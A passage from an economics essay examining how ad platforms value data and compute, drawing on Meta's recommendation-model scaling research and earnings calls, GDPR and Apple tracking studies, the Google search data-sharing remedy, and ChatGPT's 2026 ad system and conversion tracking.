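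Google and Microsoft have made conflicting claims about the value of search data, so neither company's claims should count for much. Google has long argued that the returns to search data shrink quickly. Microsoft told the European Commission that the amount of data needed to build an effective search engine was a significant barrier to entry, according to a decision that Klein and colleagues quote. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, but this is weak evidence of the data's value because the payments also bring in searches on which Google can show ads.

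In 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. According to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, these include data from Google's users and its index of the web, and the restrictions last six years. Mehta excluded data about ads, so even if the order works as intended, it will provide little direct evidence about how much predictions of ad clicks improve with more data.

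Google filed its appeal in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* quotes Google describing what it would have to hand over as "valuable assets and user data". This description can be reconciled with Google's claim that scale brings little advantage, because records that barely improve its own results could help a competitor considerably. Google would then have a reason to keep them to itself, as firms do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

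Mehta refused the postponement in May 2026, but only because the sharing was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can request a postponement again (MLex, 2026). Google and the Department have jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

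The two sides also have to settle how often Google must provide the data. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing (2026), a technical committee has a role in this, and the parties disagree about how the rules fit together. The frequency could matter as much as the quantity. A competitor that receives the records months late could use them to answer rare but lasting questions, such as how to repair an old sewing machine, but it would still have to learn about this week's news from its own users.

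## Company records on compute for ad prediction

The search studies measured how predictions improve with more data, but companies publish less about what they gain from more computing power. The most detailed public records come from Meta. Its engineers describe how its ad models respond to compute, and its quarterly accounts give its total spending. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue that quarter. This makes Meta a good place to look for evidence that ad prediction alone can create a very large demand for chips.

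### A floor under the error

Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, studied the kind of model that Meta then used to predict clicks. They trained many versions with different amounts of data, compute and parameters (another name for a model's weights), and found that the error followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L=\alpha x^{-\beta}+\gamma$$

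Here L is the error, x is the amount of data, compute or parameters, β sets how quickly the error falls as x grows, and γ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. For compute, β was between 0.12 and 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the error above γ by about a quarter.

More data and compute were still improving the model noticeably, but more parameters hardly helped. Yet Meta had increased the parameters of its recommendation models 20-fold between 2019 and 2021, while its training data grew only 2.4-fold. Ardalani and colleagues, who worked at Meta, call industry models "outrageously large". If they were right, Meta had added parameters beyond the point where they were worthwhile, while it could still gain from more data and compute. A company that can't measure its marginal returns well can easily make this mistake.

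The researchers limited this conclusion to the design they tested, and wrote that more data was the way forward until someone found a better design. The error floor also depends on the data the model has. If that data doesn't show that someone bought hiking boots yesterday, more chips can't supply the missing fact. A new design or a new kind of data could therefore lower the floor and make more compute worth buying again.

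### Why a fraction of one percent matters

Meta has since found a design that makes better use of compute. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it and measures its error by normalised entropy. To calculate this, engineers take the probability that the model gave to what happened, a click or no click, and use its negative logarithm as a penalty. They average the penalties over many ads, then divide by the average penalty for a model that always predicts the overall click rate. That baseline model therefore scores 1, and a model that gives every actual outcome a probability of 1 scores 0.

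A model can be much more useful than another and score only slightly better on this scale. In the earlier example of hikers and dancers, suppose each group sees the boot ad and the shoe ad equally often. A model that can't distinguish the groups predicts 2% every time and scores 1. A model that correctly predicts 3% and 1% scores 0.973. Its error is only 2.7% lower because nobody can know which hikers will click. But a company that used it to choose the ads would get 50% more clicks.

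Xiong and colleagues report that the new design lowered normalised entropy by about 0.25% in Meta's main ad-ranking model. Conversions rose by 4.3% in Facebook's feed and in Reels, its short-video service. They consider a fall of even 0.02% enough to affect revenue measurably.

### Moving work out of the auction

Previously, the time limit on each auction restricted how much compute Meta could use to rank ads. The ranking model handles trillions of requests a day, each within milliseconds, so it can have only a few layers and use only about 400 past events of each type.

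The two-stage design described earlier avoids much of this limit. The offline model reads a longer history than the ranking model does and uses more than 45 times as much compute to process it. It runs mainly when a person does something valuable, such as making a purchase, rather than every time an ad space comes up. It compresses the history into 2,048 numbers, which the ranking model can look up almost instantly. Xiong and colleagues found no measurable increase in delay.

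The summary loses information, partly because the offline model has no information about which ads will compete. It can't use someone's old searches for tents when scoring a boot ad and ignore them for a shoe ad. When Xiong and colleagues improved the offline model, about half of the gain reached the ranking model. They say 25% to 30% is more usual.

New techniques therefore increased the number of chips Meta could use well, and would have done so even if neither chip prices nor the ad market had changed. A company's purchases at one moment can reflect an engineering limit as much as the value of better predictions.

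### Ten times the compute for each step

Xiong and colleagues found that ten times as much compute lowered the offline model's normalised entropy by about 0.1%, whether they used it for more layers, wider layers or longer histories. This log-linear relationship has the same shape as the logarithmic curve described earlier. If going from 100 chips to 1,000 lowers the error by 0.1%, the next 0.1% takes 10,000 chips and the one after that takes 100,000.

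In August 2026 Meta wrote that this scaling law "shows no signs of saturation". That is compatible with sharply diminishing returns, since each chip in the last step adds about a hundredth as much as each chip in the first. It also doesn't rule out the 2022 floor. On a curve like the one Ardalani and colleagues fitted, if one tenfold increase gave a gain of 0.1%, the next would give about 0.074%. The difference is barely larger than the smallest change Meta treats as significant, so a curve with a floor could easily look straight over this range. Xiong and colleagues leave the upper limits of the scaling law to future work.

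The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute is worth buying on such a curve. Since half of the offline gain survives, ten times as much compute should lower the ranking model's error by about 0.05%, a fifth of the improvement Meta achieved. Xiong and colleagues valued the whole improvement at "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year. If that means $500 million, the tenfold increase in compute is worth about $100 million a year and each doubling about $30 million. On a logarithmic curve, a firm should spend 1.44 times the value of a doubling, or about $43 million a year here.

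This estimate may be too low. A 4.3% rise in conversions seems worth more than $500 million to a company then earning about $200 billion a year from ads, though the improvement may have affected only some of those ads, and advertisers who get more sales for their money may not immediately spend more. If Meta's whole ad revenue, about $240 billion a year by mid-2026, rose in proportion to conversions, a tenfold increase in compute would add almost 0.9%, or about $2 billion, and the most profitable level of compute spending would be about $0.9 billion a year.

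Even the larger figure covers only one offline model. Meta runs hundreds of others, trains many trial versions that it never uses, and needs compute to rank posts and videos. Still, judging by that figure, moving further along an existing curve seems to create a clearly limited demand for chips.

### Data that make compute more useful

A company can also get more improvement from a larger model by giving it better data. Xiong and colleagues compared models that had only the ID numbers of the ads and posts in a person's history with models that also had descriptions of their content. Increasing the model from one layer to four lowered the error by 0.07% with the ID numbers alone and by 0.118% with the descriptions added. A firm that had stopped adding layers because the gain no longer justified the expense might start again once it had the descriptions.

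This supports Zuboff's argument about scope, because a new kind of data made more compute worth buying. But the new data described content that Meta already had, so using them didn't require tracking people anywhere new.

When the history was limited to 1,000 events, an equal mix of ad views and conversions did better than either alone. People convert so rarely that a history of only conversions goes far back, to a time when their interests may have been different. A history of only ad views is more recent, but most ad views are weak evidence of what the person wants.

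Meta can also use compute in place of some data. One version of the offline model had three layers and read 1,000 events, while another had six layers and read 460. They used about the same compute and improved the ranking model equally. A rule that halved the history Meta could keep might therefore harm its predictions less than a test of the same model with less data would suggest.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, found that training data should grow faster than model size as compute increases. The OneRec Team's *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that predict, among other things, which video, ad or product a person will choose next. The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.44, and the best amount of training data grew with compute to the power 0.56. With ten times the compute, Kuaishou should therefore use about 3.6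 times as much data and a model about 2.8 times as large. A 2022 study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally.

Data should grow faster than model size to keep the two sources of error in balance, because additional data reduce error more slowly. In the formula the OneRec Team fitted, doubling the data removes about 12% of the error due to limited data, while doubling the model size removes about 21% of the error due to limited model size.

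The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. The team's method of interpreting its formula gives an exponent for data of 0.64, not 0.56. The team acknowledges that its experiments were small and that its models had already learned from ordinary text, which makes the effect of the new data harder to isolate. Some of the training data were captions and general text rather than records of behaviour. But Ardalani and colleagues also found more to gain from adding data than from adding parameters. At least in these systems, cheaper chips should make a company want more training data, as in the earlier example where each input raised the other's value.

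### Meta's largest ad model

The biggest investment in ad prediction that Meta has publicly described is its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). GEM learns from people's responses to ads and ordinary posts across Meta's apps, then transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, partly through knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's predictions. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that using GEM itself to choose ads would cost too much. Meta is therefore choosing not to buy some compute that would probably improve its predictions, which is evidence against unlimited demand at today's prices.

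Training GEM still takes a great deal of compute. In late 2025 Meta reported that it had rebuilt its training system to use 16 times as many GPUs. In 2026 it said that GEM's training compute had risen fourfold in 12 months. Over the same period, engineers doubled the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that training used, to between 20% and 25%, so the fourfold increase needed only about twice the hardware capacity. This fits a report by PPC Land that Meta doubled GEM's training cluster in the last quarter of 2025.

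Better model designs also affected how much compute was worth buying. Meta said that changes to GEM in the third quarter of 2025 doubled the benefit from adding a given amount of data and compute. If that benefit grows logarithmically, the changes would double the most profitable amount to spend. Without such changes, it would be harder to explain rising purchases by the pursuit of profit.

Meta reports cumulative gains of 6% in conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook from its work on learning from people's histories. These include the effects of what it calls "broader model innovations", so they don't measure the return on compute. A few weeks earlier, Li gave a figure of 15.7% for Facebook, for the combined effect of GEM, the work on histories and new models of users' interests. The two Facebook figures cover different sets of changes, and Meta hasn't published enough detail to reconcile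 them.

Neither figure measures a gain in revenue. Meta counts different actions as conversions, and Li has pointed out that advertisers value them differently. A model can also increase recorded purchases by showing ads to people who would have bought anyway, which is why the Meta experiment on tracking data withheld ads from some people. Meta also chooses which results to announce on earnings calls, and it probably wouldn't mention a larger model that brought no improvement.

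Ad prices give a rough estimate of what better ad performance is worth to Meta. In the second quarter of 2026, its average price per ad was 12% higher than a year earlier, which Li attributed partly to better ad performance and partly to the economy and exchange rates. If better performance explained the whole rise, it was worth about $6.4 billion that quarter, or $25 billion a year. That would pay for many chips, but the gain would come from new designs, new data and better tools for advertisers as well as compute.

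### The 2026 accounts

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the company's capital expenditure and free cash flow, roughly the cash left from the business after paying for long-lived assets.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
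| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's operating income fell because it recorded a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement over the safety of young users. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% higher than a year earlier, so the fall is weak evidence about compute. Negative free cash flow doesn't mean Meta made a loss, because Meta pays for a data centre now but will use it for many years.

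Capital expenditure is more informative. It grew by 80% while revenue grew by 26%. Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion for the full year, about twice as much as in 2025. Falling chip prices alone can't make spending grow so much faster than the revenue that depends on it, if the earlier curves apply. Some of the money went to buildings and networks that Meta needed before it could install more chips, so one year's growth overstates the long-term trend.

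The estimate from the LLaTTE results is far too small to explain this spending. Even if chips last five years, $0.9 billion a year would support a stock worth only about $4.5 billion. Including Meta's other ad models and assuming better designs would raise that figure considerably. But the $4.5 billion would have to grow about 30-fold to match one year's capital expenditure, which suggests that most of the money is for something else.

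### Ads or frontier models

Meta doesn't publish how much of its compute goes to each purpose, but its managers have described the priorities. In October 2025, Li said capital expenditure would grow in 2026 for Meta's superintelligence lab, AI in its existing apps and ads, and needs unrelated to AI. The lab, which builds Meta's most advanced general models, had the fastest-growing needs. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said a "substantial amount" of Meta's compute went to training models so that it could be a leading lab. The balance may have changed a great deal since 2021, when recommendation models, including those for ads, took more than half of the computing time Facebook used to train AI.

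Meta's managers also say that the company could profitably use more chips for ads. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the apps and ad business were operating in a "compute-starved state" because Meta was using many of its resources for future products. Li said in July 2026 that the existing business still had many profitable uses for additional compute. These statements helped justify the company's spending to investors, so Meta had a reason to emphasise them.

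If these records are accurate, they show that ad prediction hadn't reached its stopping point, but not that it lacks one. They also suggest that ads weren't the main reason for buying the latest chips. Meta could have moved chips from the lab to the ad business, yet it left the ad business short of compute, presumably because its managers expected the lab's work to be worth more in the end. Meta had also received offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid, but Zuckerberg thought selling AI products would be more profitable.

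Ads may still encourage the purchases indirectly. Zuckerberg argued in 2025 that Meta should build early in case superintelligence arrived soon. If it arrived later, Meta could use the spare capacity to improve its apps and ads. In the worst case, he said, Meta would lose some money as the equipment aged and build more slowly until it needed the capacity it already had. A profitable alternative use makes a large bet on frontier models less risky, so a company without an ad business might buy fewer chips for the same research.

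The two uses also overlap. Meta's language models produced some of the content descriptions that made LLaTTE improve faster, and by mid-2026 a language model was processing every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels. If a model both answers users' questions and helps choose their ads, no accounting rule could neatly divide its training cost between the two uses.

Meta has been less willing to make commitments for later years. Li said it was securing land and power for 2028 but would decide later whether to buy the chips. Meta can therefore still expand without paying early for equipment that loses value quickly. A company that wanted all the compute it could get at any price would have less reason to wait.

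### Falling behind on Reels

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg traced one large GPU purchase to competition with TikTok, a rival short-video app. He said a shortage of GPUs had slowed Meta as it tried to catch up. Reels needed more compute because it recommended videos from strangers as well as friends, so there were many more candidate videos to evaluate. He said he decided that Meta should never be in that position again, so he ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the feed, then doubled the order in case something else came up.

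The chips for Reels had an immediate use, and TikTok's success made a delay more damaging, as the contest model would predict. By October 2025, Reels was earning revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year. Meta had no specific use for the extra chips when it ordered them, so in that sense they were a stockpile. They may still have been a sensible precaution, since a company that finds a new use for GPUs can't always get them quickly.

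Zuckerberg's account is good evidence that a strong rival can make a company buy more compute, but its connection to ad prediction is less clear. The models had to choose videos that would keep people watching, which earns money by creating more chances to show ads. He also gave the account after demand for AI chips had soared. If the extra GPUs had stood idle, he would have been less likely to describe the order as foresight.

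The experience still seems to influence Meta's plans. In July 2026, Li cited how useful spare capacity had been for Reels as a reason to be confident about building as much as possible in 2026 and 2027. But the purchases for those years were many times larger, and the success of one earlier order is weak evidence about whether they would be worth the money.

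## How firms respond when privacy rules raise the cost of data

Meta's spending on chips rose while its revenue, models and ambitions were all changing, so it is hard to tell how the company would have reacted to a change in cost alone. Privacy rules come closer to testing this for data, because a new rule makes records more expensive or harder to get, usually without making them less useful for prediction. A company that wanted data regardless of cost would keep collecting as much as the law allowed.

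### European firms and their cloud storage

The broadest test comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. It requires firms, under threat of fines, to protect personal data, report breaches, and correct or erase people's records on request. Many compliance costs rise with the amount of data a firm holds. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues measured how firms responded, using seven years of records from a large provider of cloud storage and computing.

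Demirer and colleagues compared the change in cloud use among EU firms with the change among similar US firms (a difference-in-differences design). Comparing EU firms before and after the law would be misleading on its own, because cloud use changes for many reasons. Suppose an EU firm's storage grew from 100 gigabytes to 150 while a similar US firm's grew from 100 to 200. The estimated effect of the law would be a 25% reduction, even though the EU firm stored more than before. This estimate assumes that storage at the two firms would have grown at the same rate without the law. In the two years before the law, storage in the two regions followed similar trends.

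With about 16,000 firms on each side, they found that EU firms stored 13% less data than the comparison implied in the first year and 26% less in the second. Processing fell by 8% and then 15%. (These figures are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, the second-year falls are about 23% and 14%.)

Demirer and colleagues think firms probably did more than delete records they never used, because deleting those records wouldn't reduce processing. Cloud customers also pay for everything they store, so they already had a reason to delete what they didn't need.

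To express the law's effect as an increase in the price of data, Demirer and colleagues first estimated how firms respond to ordinary changes in cloud prices. When data become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a firm reduces its ratio of data to compute by only 3% to 4%. Data and compute are therefore strong complements, meaning that each raises the other's value. They then calculated that an average price increase of 22% would explain the shift away from data after the law. This inferred cost includes firms' fear of fines, and it depends on the assumption that European firms' technology would otherwise have followed the American trend.

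Total production costs rose far less. Data make up 23% of what these firms spend on data and compute, so the combined cost rose by about 4%. Data and compute account for about 12% of a firm's spending in software and 3% in manufacturing. Production costs therefore rose by about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, not counting fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer.

The firms' response seems too large for these costs. A 22% price rise would reduce purchases by 18% on the earlier logarithmic curve and by about 9% on the exponential one, but storage fell by more than either. A 15% drop in processing also seems large for a 4% rise in the combined cost. Fixed costs may have led some firms to abandon whole projects, or cloud use in Europe and America may have diverged after 2018 for other reasons, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

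The study covered general cloud customers, including retailers and manufacturers, but left out multinationals, so its results don't directly cover Google or Meta. Large ad platforms probably responded less. The estimated cost of data rose by 14% for the largest fifth of firms, compared with 29% for the smallest fifth. Manufacturers also reduced their storage by 40%, while software firms, which probably find data harder to do without, reduced theirs by 25%.

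### Trackers on websites

Studies of trackers are closer to the ad business. A tracker is software that a website installs, for example to sell ads or count visitors, and that also collects data about those visitors, usually for an outside company. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a French user. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology companies and 24% fewer advertising companies. By the end of the year, the number of outside technology companies had returned to its old level, but the number of advertising companies was still 6% lower.

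Weak enforcement may explain much of the recovery. European regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had time to learn that breaking the rules was cheaper than they had feared. Websites with few European visitors also cut more companies than those with many, which suggests that websites were weighing costs against benefits. Like Oracle, a website with mostly American visitors risked a fine based on its worldwide revenue for data on a small part of its audience.

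Even if the number of trackers returned to its old level, it might still have been lower than it would have been without the law, because websites had been adding trackers for more than a decade. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, tested this by comparing European publishers with publishers elsewhere until the end of 2019. The number of trackers rose in both groups, but less in Europe. They estimate that the law left each European publisher with about four fewer trackers, or 15% fewer, than it would otherwise have had.

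This comparison covers only 294 publishers, and it may understate the effect because publishers outside Europe must also follow the law for their European visitors. The two studies' findings also differ on advertising. Miller and colleagues found that the law had only a limited effect on advertising trackers, the category that fell most in the 2018 study. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the decline they observed could have had other causes, but most of the decline happened within two days of the deadline.

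Google and Facebook gained ground on their competitors. Johnson and colleagues found that market concentration, a measure of how much a few companies dominate a market, rose by 17% in the first week, mainly because websites kept Google's and Facebook's products and dropped others. For *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites until six months after the law took effect. Every company lost business, but Google lost relatively little and increased its share of advertising and analytics.

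If a website drops three small ad companies and keeps Google, Google collects no more data about the site's visitors, but three potential competitors now collect none. Less tracking can therefore strengthen the largest tracker, as with Google's cookie plan. In the contest model, Google would then have less reason to spend more on predictions, if its remaining rivals are weaker too.

### Apple's tracking prompt

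The GDPR mostly made data more expensive to use, whereas Apple let iPhone users withhold some of it. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask users for permission to track them, according to HotHardware's *Facebook Claims It Will Take A $10B Revenue Hit* (2022). *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) explains that if a user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies recognise the same phone. In Laub and colleagues' data from autumn 2023, advertisers could track 91% of Android users but only 17% of Apple users.

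Facebook had relied on such tracking to learn who bought something after seeing an ad in its app. According to a transcript published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated on a February 2022 call that Apple's changes would reduce the company's 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. That was about 8.5% of its 2021 revenue.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022), Susan Li, who later succeeded Wehner, said the estimate came partly from modelling revenue with and without the lost data. She admitted it was hard to separate Apple's effect from other changes in demand. Meta was in a public dispute with Apple and had disappointed investors with its forecast, so it had reasons to choose a high figure.

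Krouse and Varnham O'Regan's *Facebook Advertisers Unexpectedly See Recovery After Apple Mess* describes one advertiser, the creator of a drawing app, who cut his spending on Facebook ads aimed at iPhone users by about 90%, although the headline suggests that advertisers' results later improved. Some advertising money may have moved to competitors. Wehner argued that Google's search ads had probably benefited because Apple's prompt didn't apply to web browsers. Google had reported strong demand from online shops in the same quarter that Meta reported weak demand. This was a rival's interpretation, but it fits the idea that a platform loses more when its competitors keep their data.

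App developers who sold ad space also lost revenue at first. Kircher and colleagues cite an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the prompt reduced these developers' revenue per ad by 20%. Kircher and colleagues add that earlier studies of privacy changes covered effects over three months at most.

Kircher and colleagues' longer study, of Apple's 2020 cookie block, mostly covered American blogs about subjects such as food and parenting. On average, a website's revenue per ad fell 1.2% on iPhones and rose 3.7% on desktop computers. Weighting these changes by each device's share of the ads gives a net loss of only 0.2%. Larger websites lost more than the average, and the researchers expect that less specialised ones, such as news sites, would too.

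Prices for iPhone ads had recovered by mid-2021, and Kircher and colleagues attribute this to identifiers that websites supply for their own visitors. Google had started accepting these in March, and from May nearly all the iPhone ads in the sample could be personalised again. The explanation is plausible, but Apple's prompt took effect in April, and advertisers may have moved money from apps to websites, which could also have raised prices. When the study ended, ad networks that pay very little were buying a larger share of iPhone ads, so websites may still have had trouble selling the space.

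### Replacing the lost data

Meta recovered some of its data by collecting it from shops instead of phones. Suppose someone sees an ad for a kettle on Instagram and buys it from the shop's website. In *Apple Tried to Destroy Meta's Ad Business*, Shields explains that the shop's server can report the sale directly to Meta's server, which matches it to people who saw the ad. The report doesn't pass through the phone, so Apple's software can't block it. Meta gets much the same offsite data as before, though the shop has to set up the connection.

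Meta also relied more on statistical estimates. Under Apple's rules it received less detailed and often delayed sales reports, so it had to infer which ads had worked from results for groups of people. Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, said these estimates were easier to make for large campaigns than for small ones. By the end of 2021 Meta had closed about half of one gap in its count of sales. Li warned that this was a small part of the problem, because worse measurement also made it harder to choose who should see the next ad.

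The third response was to use more compute. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results* (2022), Mark Zuckerberg said the company was rebuilding its ad systems because it had less data, and that AI could deliver better ads "while using less data". He also planned to keep expanding Meta's computing power. The company expected capital expenditure of $29 billion to $34 billion in 2022, compared with an annual rate of $22 billion in the last quarter of 2021. Li said much of the increase in AI spending would go towards ranking ads, posts and videos.

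Meta was also buying chips to compete with TikTok, so it isn't clear how much of this spending Apple caused. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reports that Meta's ad revenue reached $55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 33% in a year, but Meta might have earned even more with the data it lost. In AdExchanger's *Meta Is Betting on Three Acronyms*, Li says the prompt was still reducing revenue despite the company's progress.

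### Using more compute when data are scarce

Meta responded differently from the firms in the cloud study, which used less compute as well as less data, perhaps because Meta was less willing to accept worse results. The cloud study's estimates imply that if the cost of data rose 22%, a firm that kept its results the same would use about 7% less data and 1.5% more compute. A firm willing to accept worse results would use less of both.

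Most cloud customers seem to have accepted doing less. Meta had billions of dollars of ad revenue to protect and competitors that could take it, so it had a much stronger reason to maintain the quality of its predictions. It could also change its models. As the LLaTTE experiments later showed, a deeper model with a shorter history can do as well as a shallower one with a longer history. Such a redesign takes years and skilled engineers, which a small firm renting cloud storage doesn't have.

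### Less data or different data

These responses may mean that firms want less data when it costs more, or that they want as much as before and look for it elsewhere. The cloud study supports the first explanation, because European firms' total storage fell relative to that of American firms, even counting any substitutes they found. Apple's changes provide better evidence for the second. Ad companies replaced cookies with other identifiers, and shops' servers sent Meta records that phones no longer supplied. No public figures show whether Meta ended up with less data in total.

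Both responses are to be expected from a firm that compares costs with benefits. Looking for a substitute takes money and time, so a firm does it only for data valuable enough to justify the effort. Meta could have avoided some of Apple's restrictions by persuading people to buy things inside its own apps, which would have turned offsite data into first-party data. Wehner said this would help but ranked it below improving the existing systems.

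Substitution also depends on how much a rule covers. Apple blocked particular identifiers for only some people, so companies could change their methods or advertise to people they could still track. Rules protecting children left far fewer alternatives. Kircher and Foerderer found that creators made considerably fewer videos for children after YouTube stopped targeting ads at them (cited in Kircher and colleagues).

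## Company records on AI assistants: advertising, subscriptions, chat data and compute

Meta has to infer what Facebook users want from what they click, while people tell an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT what they want, often in detail. For example, someone might ask for a bicycle under $800 for a five-mile commute with a steep hill at the end. OpenAI should therefore need less tracking data than Meta to choose a relevant ad. But OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and usage fees from businesses, and every answer takes a lot of computing power whether or not an ad appears below it. The advertising record is therefore a better guide to how much data a company like OpenAI will want than to how many chips it will buy.

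### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only adults on the Free plan or the cheap Go subscription may see them, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't put ads in temporary chats or near conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

Suppose someone on the Free plan asks about the commuter bicycle. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the person wants from several turns of the conversation and runs the auction. The system considers each ad's headline, text and landing page, along with "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains that a hint helps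 with matching but doesn't guarantee a place in any particular conversation.

The guide describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, much like Google's. Advertisers set a maximum price per click or per thousand showings, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI doesn't publish how it calculates relevance. If it uses only the predicted click rate, a shop that bids $3 and has a 2% chance of a click beats one that bids $5 and has a 1% chance, and pays about $2.50 a click. The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. OpenAI says the chat model runs on a separate system, can't see the ad unless the user shares it, and doesn't change its answers to suit advertisers.

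A wrong forecast costs OpenAI money here for the same reasons it costs Google money, so OpenAI has the same reason to want data that improve the forecast.

### Which data the ads use

Press accounts disagree about whether ChatGPT uses people's earlier conversations to choose ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, writes that it uses past chats only if the user opts in. That is right for Europe but not necessarily elsewhere. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI personalises ads only with the user's consent. People who refuse can choose generic ads, or no ads with lower free usage limits. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), personalisation depends on the user's settings, but the policy doesn't specify the defaults. A screenshot on OpenAI's page for users shows personalised ads and past chats both turned on,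 which suggests but doesn't establish that they are on by default.

| Setting | Data that OpenAI may use to choose the ad |
| --- | --- |
| Generic ads in Europe | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device |
| Personalisation off, elsewhere | Current chat and basic context such as general location and language |
| Personalisation on | All of the above, plus past chats, memories of the user, ads the person has seen or clicked, and information from advertisers |

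ChatGPT's ads in Europe are contextual by default and become behavioural with personalisation. Contextual advertising may work unusually well in ChatGPT, because a long conversation reveals more than a search query. In Mosaffa and Rafieian's study of mobile ads, context alone provided about half of the gain in clicks from context, location and behaviour combined, and the context was little more than the app and the time of day. Nobody has published a similar comparison for ChatGPT, although OpenAI could easily make one by turning off personalisation for a random group of users.

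OpenAI widened the range of data it could use soon after it began selling ads. According to PPC Land, OpenAI first disclosed explicitly that it receives purchase records from advertisers in its policy of 30 April 2026. That was less than twelve weeks after its first ad test. In Europe, the August version of OpenAI's policy included clauses on personalised ads and on purchase data from advertisers that were not in the June version.

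### Following the buyer to the shop

An advertiser that wants sales instead of clicks has to tell OpenAI when someone buys, and OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains how. When a user clicks the bicycle ad, OpenAI adds a code to the address of the shop's page, and the OpenAI pixel on the shop's website saves the code in a cookie. If the user buys the bicycle two days later, the pixel reports the sale along with the code, and OpenAI matches the sale to the click. The shop's server can also report the sale directly, as with Meta's system.

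Sometimes the code is missing, for instance because the person clicked on a phone and bought on a laptop. The pixel can then look for details such as an email address in forms on the shop's website and send them as scrambled codes, which are matched in the same way as those in California's deletion system. OpenAI also estimates some conversions from patterns in the sales it could match.

OpenAI asks shops to send every sale they are permitted to share, including sales with no click code. Some of these buyers will never have seen an ad in ChatGPT. Meta collects the same kind of offsite data. Even when a chat shows what someone wants, it doesn't show whether they bought it. In the Meta experiment, aiming ads at likely clickers instead of likely buyers raised the cost of a new customer by 31%. The difference could be smaller for ChatGPT, since someone who has just described the bicycle they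 need may be quite likely to buy one after clicking.

Advertisers seem to have expected these tools from the start. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* quotes the analyst Debra Aho Williamson calling bidding by the click and reports of sales "basic building blocks" that advertisers need before they feel comfortable testing ChatGPT. By August, advertisers were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales in most campaigns. Google and Facebook took years to get from their first ads to this kind of tracking, but OpenAI could copy a method that already worked and that its customers were used to.

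### What the ads earn

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. The rate may fall below $3 billion in January, after the holiday season.

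For comparison, Google's yearly revenue first passed $1 billion in 2003. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise but doubts that the two cases are the same. One difference is that ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when it showed its first ad.

OpenAI's forecasts are much larger. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $25 billion in 2028 and $100 billion in 2030. The first figure looks doubtful as a total for the year. Even at annual rates of $1 billion from April, $2 billion from September and $3 billion in December, ads would have brought in less than $1.2 billion in 2026. OpenAI will have met its 2026 forecast only if it meant the annual rate at the end of the year.

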